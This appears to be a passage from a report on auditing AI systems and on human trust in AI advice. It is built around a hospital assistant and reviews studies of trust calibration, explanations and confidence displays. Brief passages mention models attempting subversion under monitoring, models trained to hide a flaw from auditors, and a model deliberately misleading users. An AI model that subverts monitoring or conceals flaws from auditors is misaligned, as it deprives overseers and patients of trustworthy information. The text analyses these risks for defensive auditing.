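Brundage and colleagues also don't list detection rates among the recommended contents of an audit report, which include its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. In one of their sample conclusions for assurance level 1, auditors spent three weeks with black-box access and found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader can't work out how much this result should lower their estimate of the risk without knowing how often the same auditors find such an ability in a model that has it.

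The hospital's auditor could measure the detection rate by running an auditing game alongside the audit. The supplier would make 40 copies of the assistant, plant a bias in 20 of them, and not reveal which. If the auditor found 12 of the 20, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 per cent. With the same prior and false-alarm rate as before, a clean audit of the real assistant would then lower the risk from 10 to about 4.5 per cent. Across that interval, the remaining risk would range from 2.2 to 7.0 per cent. The auditor would still have to argue that a planted bias resembles one that might arise by accident.

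Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building audits around developers' specific safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or refute these claims and report on them publicly. This suits selective trust because a user can rely on one claim and not on another. One of the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo confirmed it, the finding would be useful to someone who relies on OpenAI's monitoring, but a doctor would learn nothing from it about the quality of a treatment suggestion.

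### What is a weak audit good for?

If an audit finds that a finished model is dangerous, the developer can usually repair it, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to give developers the chance to do so before publishing. Some safety researchers have doubted that auditing a finished model achieves much, but their argument doesn't account for repair. They reason that a sound model would have been safe without the audit, and that if a developer withholds a dangerous one, a less careful rival may release a similar model.

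Even the weaker audit in the first calculation finds 222 of the 1,000 flawed models. If their developers repair them all, the share of flawed models among the 10,000 falls from 10 to 7.8 per cent. Hospitals as a group benefit, although each one still learns little about its own assistant from a clean result. The benefit disappears if a developer merely trains the model until the auditors' questions no longer reveal the flaw. The auditors should therefore check a repair with questions that the developer hasn't seen.

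An audit can also deter a supplier from biasing its model. Suppose a drug company offers to pay the supplier to favour its products, and the auditors would discover this 22.2 per cent of the time. A supplier that cares only about money will refuse if being caught would cost it more than about four and a half times the payment. If the prospect of an audit lowers the prior probability of such a bias from 10 to 5 per cent, a clean result from the weaker audit leaves a risk of 4.1 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent after a clean result from the stronger audit when it deters nobody.

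Deterrence works only on deliberate choices, and only if people expect discovery to hurt them. It doesn't prevent a bias that the model learned accidentally from its training data. It also weakens if the supplier can choose its auditor, keep relevant evidence out of the report, or update the model after the audit. The hospital could write the audit into its contract, with a right to publish the findings, a duty on the supplier to announce every update, and a penalty large enough to deter violations.

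## Do people trust separate functions separately?

Suppose an audit finds that the hospital's assistant writes good summaries but favours one manufacturer in its treatment suggestions. The hospital might keep both functions and warn its doctors about the bias. The warning works only if the doctors become more careful with the suggestions and keep using the summaries as before. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people divide their trust this way, mostly with machines much simpler than a language model.

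Their experiments compare two hypotheses. Under component-specific trust, a fault lowers people's trust only in the part that failed. Under system-wide trust, it also lowers their trust in the parts that still work.

Early results suggested that people trust a system's components separately. In experiments from 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that in these experiments, trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. Most later experiments suggested that trust in one component does affect trust in the others.

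### Watching gauges

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 participants to watch two gauges for faults while they tracked a moving target in a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, whose verdict participants could accept or ignore. One aid could be more reliable than the other. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system, and did not judge each aid independently.

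With two gauges, a faulty aid makes up half of the system, and people might treat a larger system differently. Rice and Geels (2010) therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and dropped the tracking task, but distrust still spread to the perfect aids. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, used eight gauges, with one aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and seven that were always right. Participants still relied less on the perfect aids. A journal article by Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), also covers an eight-gauge task.

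In the eight-gauge task, distrust spread more when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults. Participants became slower to believe the other aids' alarms and less willing to assume that nothing was wrong when those aids were silent. If doctors react the same way, needless interaction alerts could reduce their trust in the summaries more than missed interactions would, although a missed interaction may do more harm to a patient.

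A single reliability estimate for a whole system leads to errors when some of its aids are more reliable than others. If one of n aids is right 70 per cent of the time and the others are always right, their average reliability is 1 − 0.3/n. The table shows the errors a person would make by applying this average to every aid.

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Each perfect aid underrated by | Faulty aid overrated by |
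|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

As a system gains more aids, someone who averages trust across them comes closer to trusting the good ones as much as they deserve, but overtrusts the bad one more. In a product with many functions, the larger danger may therefore be overreliance on the one that fails. Real participants don't usually average so completely. Lopez and colleagues describe a "pull-down" effect, in which people lose the most trust in the faulty part but also lose some in the others. They add that system-wide trust can slow people down, worsen their performance and lead them to check reliable parts more than necessary.

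### Does it help to tell people how reliable each part is?

Participants in these experiments usually had to work out how reliable each aid was, so some of the spread could come from uncertainty. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) tested this with four gauges and aids that were 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Information about the aids and feedback on results improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern.

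Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, reports a more realistic test with 161 students. Each supervised four simulated drones, whose software labelled ground vehicles as friendly or enemy. Participants could accept the label or first look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some participants all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. Half of the conditions gave participants each drone's accuracy in advance and feedback after every response.

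Without this information, participants who had a faulty drone trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. With it, trust ratings came closer to each drone's real accuracy, but performance improved only slightly, and the faulty drone still worsened results with the perfect ones. Similarly, if a hospital gave its doctors accuracy figures for each function, a survey might show that they knew which function was weak, while their decisions changed much less.

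Making the parts look different doesn't seem to get people to trust them separately, either. In a 2018 experiment that Lopez and colleagues describe, Kluck and colleagues gave some participants four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. These participants' trust was as system-wide as that of people whose drones looked alike.

When one device fails, people also trust other devices less, even if they have only read about them. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that their automation had failed. Participants who read this version gave lower trust ratings to the masks and to other devices on the plane, including the autopilot, the landing gear and the seat video screens. A second survey of 120 people found the same pattern in a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light.

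Age, gender, income and familiarity with automation did not predict whose distrust would spread, but people who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the other devices. This trait explained about a fifth of the variation in both surveys, but it is close to what the surveys were measuring, so it doesn't explain much about why distrust spreads. The surveys also recorded opinions about imaginary trips, and a passenger who distrusts an autopilot can't do much about it.

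### When only the faulty part loses trust

Lopez and colleagues thought people might separate the parts of a system more easily if each part seemed to be a different agent. They had 82 students use a simulated smart home that could set the lights in four rooms. For half the students, one voice assistant controlled every room. For the others, each room had its own assistant with its own name and voice. The system worked perfectly for 12 trials. In the next 48, the living room lights failed 40 per cent of the time, while the other rooms still worked perfectly.

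The table gives the average trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Other three rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room. With one voice, trust fell in the living room and rose in the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice encouraged system-wide trust, because a fault in one room affected ratings of the rest, and that four voices encouraged component-specific trust.

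The first half of this conclusion is doubtful. System-wide trust normally means that a fault in one part lowers trust in the others, but here ratings of the other parts rose. The students with one voice also ended up rating the working rooms 44 points above the faulty one, compared with 18 points for the students with four voices. The real difference in reliability was 40 points. Trust ratings aren't estimates of reliability, but on this evidence the trust of the students with one voice was more useful. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that these students may simply have been learning how good the working rooms were, since all the ratings had started below 50, when the system was making no errors.

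The students' behavior was clearly selective. After the fault appeared, they automated the living room less often and the other rooms more often, and the number of voices made no significant difference. But the task was easy. It had no time limit, students could set the lights by hand, and the assistant announced each failure and named the room. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure may have less freedom to treat each part separately. They also note that most experiments last less than an hour, while Lee and Moray's, which ran over several sessions, were among the few to find component-specific trust. Both points matter on a hospital ward, where doctors are often in a hurry but will use the same assistant for months.

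An unreliable part can also make a reliable one look better by comparison. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people search a simulated office building with two teammates of different reliability. One teammate's reliability biased people's trust in the other, and the size and direction of the bias depended on whether people believed the teammates were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots.

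The functions of the hospital's assistant differ from one another much more than a set of gauges do, and distrust may spread less between unlike tasks. In a thesis from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies*, Atchley (2023) had participants supervise three automated tasks that looked different and did different things. When the one involving animals became less reliable, participants lost trust only in that task. But errors in the coding of another task, which used dials, compromised the results. Atchley treats the findings as support for the idea that distrust doesn't spread between dissimilar tasks, though they are too weak to establish it.

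Studies of robot swarms are sometimes cited as evidence of system-wide trust, though they test something slightly different. A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) disabled between 5 and 50 per cent of a simulated swarm of 256 robots and found no significant effect on trust, but they had only 23 participants, which they said was too few. In a later online study, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its robots had failed, even after allowing for how many targets the swarm found. But people use a swarm as a unit and can't send one robot's work to a colleague for checking. Lower trust in the whole swarm is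 therefore weaker evidence that people fail to distinguish reliable parts from faulty ones than lower trust in a perfect gauge is.

### From one answer to another

Unlike a set of gauges or drones, a language model has no list of separate parts that a person can count. A doctor who sees the assistant answer one question well has to decide for herself which other questions that answer is evidence about.

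*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) tested whether seeing how a model did on one question changed people's beliefs about how it would do on another. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks used to evaluate language models. Most pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, so people evidently don't treat every answer as evidence about the whole model. The researchers could partly predict which pairs would change beliefs.

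People may still generalise wrongly. They may expect a model that explains a hard concept well to get an easy sum right, because a person who could explain the concept would. The researchers found that, where mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. An invented example with 100 questions shows how this can happen.

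| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer correctly | 80 | 65 |
| Questions people give it | 90 | 50 |
| Right answers people receive | 74 | 47 |
| Wrong answers people receive | 16 | 3 |

People gain more from the stronger model (58 versus 44) when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. They gain more from the weaker model (35 versus 10) when a wrong answer does four times as much harm, because its failures are easier to anticipate. A hospital that chose between two assistants by average accuracy would miss that the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

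*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of what goes wrong when people work with AI, describes a halo effect, in which people mistake success on a specific task for broad competence. In the best-known experiment on uneven competence, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it worked faster and produced better results than those who didn't. On a task chosen because the model handled it badly, consultants with the model were less likely to reach the right answer. Models' abilities have changed a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about which tasks suit a current model. But it does show that skilled professionals can fail to notice when a task is one that a model won't help them with.

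One system's failure can also reduce trust in unrelated systems. In 2023 experiments, Longoni and colleagues told people about an error by either a government algorithm or a human official. People generalised more from the algorithm's error to other algorithms than from the official's error to other officials, apparently because they thought algorithms were more alike. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes two related findings. In one study, people who had worked with several prediction algorithms became less willing to use the others after one performed badly. In another, people generalised their distrust more strongly to all AI systems after seeing an AI behave harmfully than to all humans after seeing a human do the same.

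However, people don't always blame the AI when an expert using it fails. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) asked people to judge a human expert who either succeeded or failed. Among the 219 people whose expert had AI support, failure lowered trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team. The researchers didn't test whether the effect on the expert was significantly larger than the effect on the AI, so the AI may have lost some trust too. If the pattern holds, a bad decision based on an AI assistant's advice might reduce trust in the doctor who made it but not in the assistant.

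### When should distrust spread?

In the gauge experiments, the researchers set the reliability of each aid separately, so a fault in one carried no information about the rest. Participants had no way of knowing this at the start. While people have little experience of a part, they can reasonably use the rest of the system as a rough guide to it, and they should depend on that guide less as the part builds up a record of its own. One simple version of this rule, for the assistant's summaries, is

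estimated accuracy = (correct summaries + k × m) / (summaries checked + k).

Here m is the accuracy of the other functions, and k is the number of summaries that this indirect evidence counts for. Suppose the other functions are right 70 per cent of the time and k is 10. After five summaries, all correct, the doctor's estimate is (5 + 7) / 15, or 80 per cent. After 90 correct summaries it is (90 + 7) / 100, or 97 per cent. If her estimate were still 80 per cent at that point, she would be making the mistake that the experiments describe. Shaw's informed participants already knew how accurate each drone was, so their k should have been close to zero from the beginning, and the remaining pull-down is hard to defend.

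The rule is a form of Bayesian updating, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tests people against a similar standard. Its participants work with one AI partner on three tasks, and the researchers control the partner's accuracy on each. Under the formula above, the order of the results does not affect the final estimate, but there is already some evidence that people depart from this standard. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, cites research in which people's expectations of such systems depended on the path of their earlier experience and changed only cautiously from task to task. A doctor whose first week with the assistant happened to go badly may therefore underrate it long after better results have come in.

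The value of k should depend on whether the functions are likely to fail for the same reason. If the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names in a treatment suggestion, it may well confuse them in a summary too, so the doctor should check both. If the laboratory's data feed has gone down, she should doubt every function that uses blood results, but a summary of the nurses' notes may be fine. If someone has set the threshold for interaction alerts too low, the fault is outside the model and affects only the alerts. Doubt should spread most widely when there are signs that the model is misleading its users on purpose, because bad behaviour spread so far in the experiments on emergent misalignment. A failure should also usually change trust in other functions more than a success does, because a failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass, as the earlier calculation with a shared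 flaw showed.

It can also be right to stop using a whole system when people distrust only one part of it. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. An operator should shut down the whole plant after one failure, even if she fully trusts the other subsystems. The same would apply in the hospital if the assistant wrote a summary, based a treatment suggestion on it and sent the order to the pharmacy without anyone reading the summary or the suggestion first.

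Users often can't see which functions depend on the same model or data. Two buttons on the doctor's screen may use the same language model or different ones, and products from different companies may run on the same model. In the smart home, changing the number of voices changed how people divided their trust, even though the lights worked the same way. If a supplier gave each of the assistant's functions its own name and voice, doctors might treat a shared flaw as a problem with only one function. The hospital should ask the supplier which functions use the same model and data, and tell its doctors, so that they know which other functions to check when one fails.

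## Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Designers often add explanations to an AI's suggestions to help people follow more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. A doctor who knows that an assistant's treatment suggestions are right 60% of the time, for example, still has to decide whether to follow each one. In many experiments, explanations have made people follow more of an AI's advice without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Explanations seem to help most when people can check them quickly.

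### Measuring appropriate reliance

If a doctor gives the same diagnosis as the assistant, she may have followed its advice or reached that diagnosis by herself. To tell which, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before they see the advice and a final answer afterwards. They set aside the cases in which the first answer and the advice match. From the rest they calculate two rates:

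relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people change to the correct advice / all wrong first answers where the advice is correct

relative self-reliance = right first answers that people keep / all right first answers where the advice is wrong.

Someone who relied on the model perfectly would score 100 per cent on both, but this requires recognising the model's errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that nobody can pick out errors that follow no pattern. In that case, people do best by always following the model if it is more accurate than they are, and never following it if it is less accurate.

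The two rates can't be worked out from the accuracy of people's final decisions alone. Suppose the hospital adds a program that looks for fractures on X-rays. On 1,000 images, the program is right 80 per cent of the time and the doctors' first answers are right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 560 images and both are wrong on 60. Only the program is right on 240, and only the doctor is right on the other 140. Ahmed and Costa both keep their first answer when the program agrees with it, but they respond differently when it disagrees.

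| | Ahmed | Costa |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts correct advice (240 images) | 168 (70%) | 84 (35%) |
| Resists wrong advice (140 images) | 42 (30%) | 126 (90%) |
| Final answers correct (1,000 images) | 770 | 770 |

Both doctors end up with 77 per cent accuracy. But Ahmed accepts 70 per cent of the advice that contradicts him, whether it is right or wrong, so he could do as well by choosing at random which advice to accept. Costa accepts 35 per cent of the correct advice and only 10 per cent of the wrong advice, so she can partly tell them apart. Ahmed gives up 98 right answers because of the program's advice, and Costa gives up 14. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important, because advice that leads a doctor to give up a right answer leaves the patient worse off.

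Neither doctor does as well as the program alone, which is right on 800 images. A doctor beats it only if the errors she catches outnumber the correct answers she rejects. Ahmed catches 42 errors and rejects 72 correct answers, while Costa catches 126 and rejects 156. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) set out the general mathematics and show that outperforming both the person and the model depends on their ability to correct each other's errors. They also analyse seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct a model less because it is much more accurate than they are, so the combination may fail to beat the model alone.

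### A mixed record

Experiments on explanations have given conflicting results. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier studies of explanations that showed which features of a case mattered most to an AI's answer. These explanations improved appropriate reliance in two studies, worsened it in two and had no effect in one. In one of the studies where reliance worsened, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported the same year that people who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice a large error, apparently because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the case.

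Schemmer and colleagues tested the same kind of explanation on 200 people, using their own measure. The explanations made people adopt more of the correct advice but did not change how often they resisted wrong advice. Example-based explanations seem to involve more of a trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown examples adopted correct advice more often than people shown important features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people shown no explanation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that drop was 1.0 to 24.6 per cent.

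Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Explanations and other interventions improved it in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the results are weak evidence of how experienced doctors would behave.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Like Ahmed and Costa, the people may still have done better than they would have without the AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites another meta-analysis, which found no significant difference in performance between people given an AI's advice with explanations and people given only the advice.

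### An explanation that hides the problem

Explanations can also mislead people about a whole model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a program to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender, which law students in a survey had most often said it should ignore. It didn't use previous jail time or failures to appear in court, which the students considered most relevant.

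The program was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show it to people in full. They also produced three explanations of it, each a simpler set of rules that matched the program's answer for 97 to 99 per cent of defendants. They showed 41 law students either the program or one of the explanations, and asked the students whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the program |
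|---|---|---|---|
| The program in full | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation with the features students wanted | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

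An explanation can leave out race and still match the program's outputs because other input features carry some of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every one of a model's outputs and still mislead. Matching outputs therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Similarly, a label for one of a model's internal features can predict when the feature is active without describing what the feature does.

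A supplier that wanted to sell a flawed model could choose its explanations in the same way. The researchers let six other students explore the bail program for themselves, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but partial transparency is probably safer when the user rather than the supplier chooses which part to see.

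### Splitting the advice into parts

Even true information about how a model works may not help people judge its answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professionals. Each judged 16 real listings with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

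The researchers had asked the model about each car three times, giving it only photographs the first time, only specifications such as mileage the second time, and both the third time. Every participant saw the verdict based on both as advice. Half the participants also saw the verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group received a written explanation of every verdict they saw. Three car experts had decided which prices were in fact reasonable.

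The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which made agreement uninformative. Before the experiment, they registered their prediction that the separate verdicts would improve appropriate reliance, mostly by serving as a warning when the photographs and specifications conflicted.

The table shows what happened. The gap is the number of percentage points by which people followed correct advice more often than wrong advice.

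| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| All of these | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent as people saw more, but the gap between how often they followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice hardly changed. Each figure for wrong advice comes from only about 240 decisions, so the small changes in that gap could easily be due to chance. Participants became more willing to follow the model but not noticeably better at telling when it was wrong.

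The researchers did not ask participants for a first answer before showing them the advice, so these figures aren't the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues defined. Some people counted as following the advice would have given the same answer without it.

The effect of explanations is easiest to see when the groups with and without separate verdicts are combined. People followed correct advice 69.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a drop that could be chance. Because the advice was right 75 per cent of the time, the share of correct decisions was

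- without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 ≈ 62.4 per cent;
- with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6 + 0.25 × 37.7 ≈ 65.4 per cent.

The whole gain of three percentage points in accuracy comes from following correct advice, and it was narrowly significant on the preregistered one-sided test. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have been right 75 per cent of the time, more often than any group in the experiment, but would have caught no errors. A hospital that judged explanations by accuracy alone might therefore conclude that they had made its doctors better at judging advice when they had only made them more likely to follow it.

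### Why did agreement persuade people?

The separate verdicts affected people's decisions only when they agreed.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

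When the verdicts agreed, seeing them made people's decisions about 3.8 percentage points more accurate, because the advice was usually right. But if people responded the same way to a model that was right 60 per cent of the time, like the assistant's treatment suggestions, they would gain only about half a point (0.6 × 9.2 − 0.4 × 12.5). At 55 per cent, the interaction checker's accuracy for newly licensed drugs, they would lose about half a point.

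People may have treated the two verdicts as independent opinions. If two independent advisers are each right 75 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are both right in 56.25 per cent of cases and both wrong in 6.25 per cent, so when they agree, they are right 90 per cent of the time. But both verdicts on the cars came from the same model, which may have made the same mistake twice. A doctor could also mistake two verdicts for independent evidence if the assistant told her that a patient's notes and laboratory results both supported its diagnosis, since one model would have interpreted both. Mishra and colleagues suggest that people may have followed an apparent majority, but their experiment can't establish the reason.

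It is harder to say why people ignored disagreement. Nobody had told them what it meant, and each explanation covered only one verdict, not the conflict between verdicts. The photographs also tended to produce favourable verdicts, so a conflict may not have seemed important. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts for each car. Participants never found out whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't have learned from experience whether agreement or disagreement was a useful sign. In a real product, disagreement might well predict errors, and people might learn to use it.

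### Correcting the intermediate steps

Concept bottleneck models, which base their decisions on named concepts such as "reduced kidney function", offer another way to split advice into parts. Mishra and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which people who saw a model's estimates of these concepts agreed with it more often but did not make more accurate decisions. Their agreement reflected the model's real performance only when they could also correct those estimates.

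A doctor can test a single answer if she can correct the concepts behind it. Suppose the interaction checker has wrongly recorded that a patient has reduced kidney function. If she corrects it and the warning disappears, she knows the warning depended on the mistake. If she could only read the list of concepts, she might notice the error but wouldn't know whether it mattered. She has to know the patient's real kidney function, so this works only for concepts she can judge for herself.

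The benefit of more detail may depend on the user's experience. Mishra and colleagues cite another study in which more detailed output from a medical imaging system was most useful to people with less experience. In a different study, clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves.

### Evidence one click away

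An explanation of how a model reached its answer differs from evidence about whether the answer is right. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave people both. They asked 208 participants to assess an AI's verdicts, half of which were wrong, on eight factual claims taken from fact-checking websites. Participants had up to five minutes for each claim and could use the verdict or choose to do more research.

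One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with only 31 per cent certainty. Participants could open the two short documents the AI had based its verdict on. According to one, a windmill on a good site could produce as much energy as it took to build within three years.

One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty. Another also saw reasons for the verdict, with references to the documents, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty.

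| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups used correct verdicts far more often than wrong ones, and neither kind of explanation made a significant difference. The gap was about 37 points, roughly three times the gap in the used-car experiment. That fits the idea that people judge advice better when they can look at evidence, but the tasks were different, and choosing to do more research is easier than overruling the AI. Everyone in this experiment could open the documents, so we don't know how well people would have done without them.

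Only three participants never opened a document. In an earlier study, people who had to follow links to outside websites opened at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Convenience is a likely reason for the difference. Warren and colleagues also mention that their explanations referred directly to the documents and that fact-checking may have felt more important than answering ordinary questions.

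Participants with explanations opened fewer documents. They may have learned enough from the explanations, and there was no clear sign that reading less made them accept more errors. But the documents in this experiment were short, and the explanations generally pointed to relevant passages. A doctor who reads only the passages the assistant cites from a long medical record might miss an important one it left out.

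People also judged the documents by unreliable signs. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as evidence that a source was respectable. A false document with many statistics might have persuaded them too.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, includes the experiment. Sun separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it seems sensible to people, whether it helps them achieve their goal, and whether it is faithful to the model. The windmill explanation could be helpful without being faithful, like a chain of thought that a pharmacist can check.

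### When can people check an explanation?

Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI mainly when they let people verify its answer. This would account for much of the conflicting evidence. In the car experiment, the explanations described the model's reasoning but added no evidence about the car, so a buyer who didn't know what the car was worth still couldn't tell whether the model's answer was right.

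Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people AI advice on mazes and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Finding the way out of a maze may take several minutes, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

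This weighing can be written as a simple rule. A check is worth its cost if

time to check < (chance of an error) × (chance that the check finds it) × (time lost if nobody finds it).

Suppose 5 in 100 of the assistant's summaries contain an error, a check finds 90 per cent of the errors, and each missed error takes up 20 minutes of staff time later. A check then saves an average of up to 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 0.9 minutes, or 54 seconds. Reading through the notes might take five minutes, so a busy doctor would probably skip it. If each sentence in the summary linked to its source note, and checking the links took 20 seconds, the check would be worthwhile. Errors that could injure a patient would justify a much longer check, but doctors in a hurry may not make one.

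Even with links like these, the doctor can't tell that a summary has omitted an allergy unless she has a separate list of the patient's allergies or reads the notes. An explanation that is easy to check in one respect could make her overconfident about the rest.

An error can also show up as a contradiction inside the explanation. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Some participants in the fact-checking experiment said they found mistakes by comparing the AI's reasons with the documents. This works only if the explanation contains the mistake in a form the reader can recognise. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw, and even explanations with no useful information sometimes make people trust a system more.

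Explanations could therefore help the hospital's doctors judge some treatment suggestions but not others. A doctor can check the reasons for a lower dose against a blood result and the dosing guideline. But if the assistant recommends one of two similar drugs because the patient is "more likely to respond", she may have no quick way to check that claim. The hospital should test each kind of explanation with its own doctors, include some suggestions it knows are wrong, and record each doctor's answer before and after she sees the advice.

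## What else helps people rely selectively?

A hospital can help its doctors rely on a model selectively without explaining the model's reasoning. It can show them how confident the model is, warn them about its known weaknesses, make them decide before they see its advice, or let them choose when to use it. Any of these could make doctors more cautious about all of the model's advice, so the test is whether they reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones.

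### Showing the model's confidence

A language model's confidence contains some information about which of its answers are right, but users may never receive it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information fails to reach them. Participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

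The researchers then paired randomly chosen right answers with randomly chosen wrong ones. The models' confidence was higher for the right answer in 75 to 78 per cent of these pairs. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer in only 59 to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. Participants gave higher estimates when the model expressed more certainty, and also when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A doctor might therefore trust a treatment suggestion more because the assistant wrote a paragraph about it instead of a sentence.

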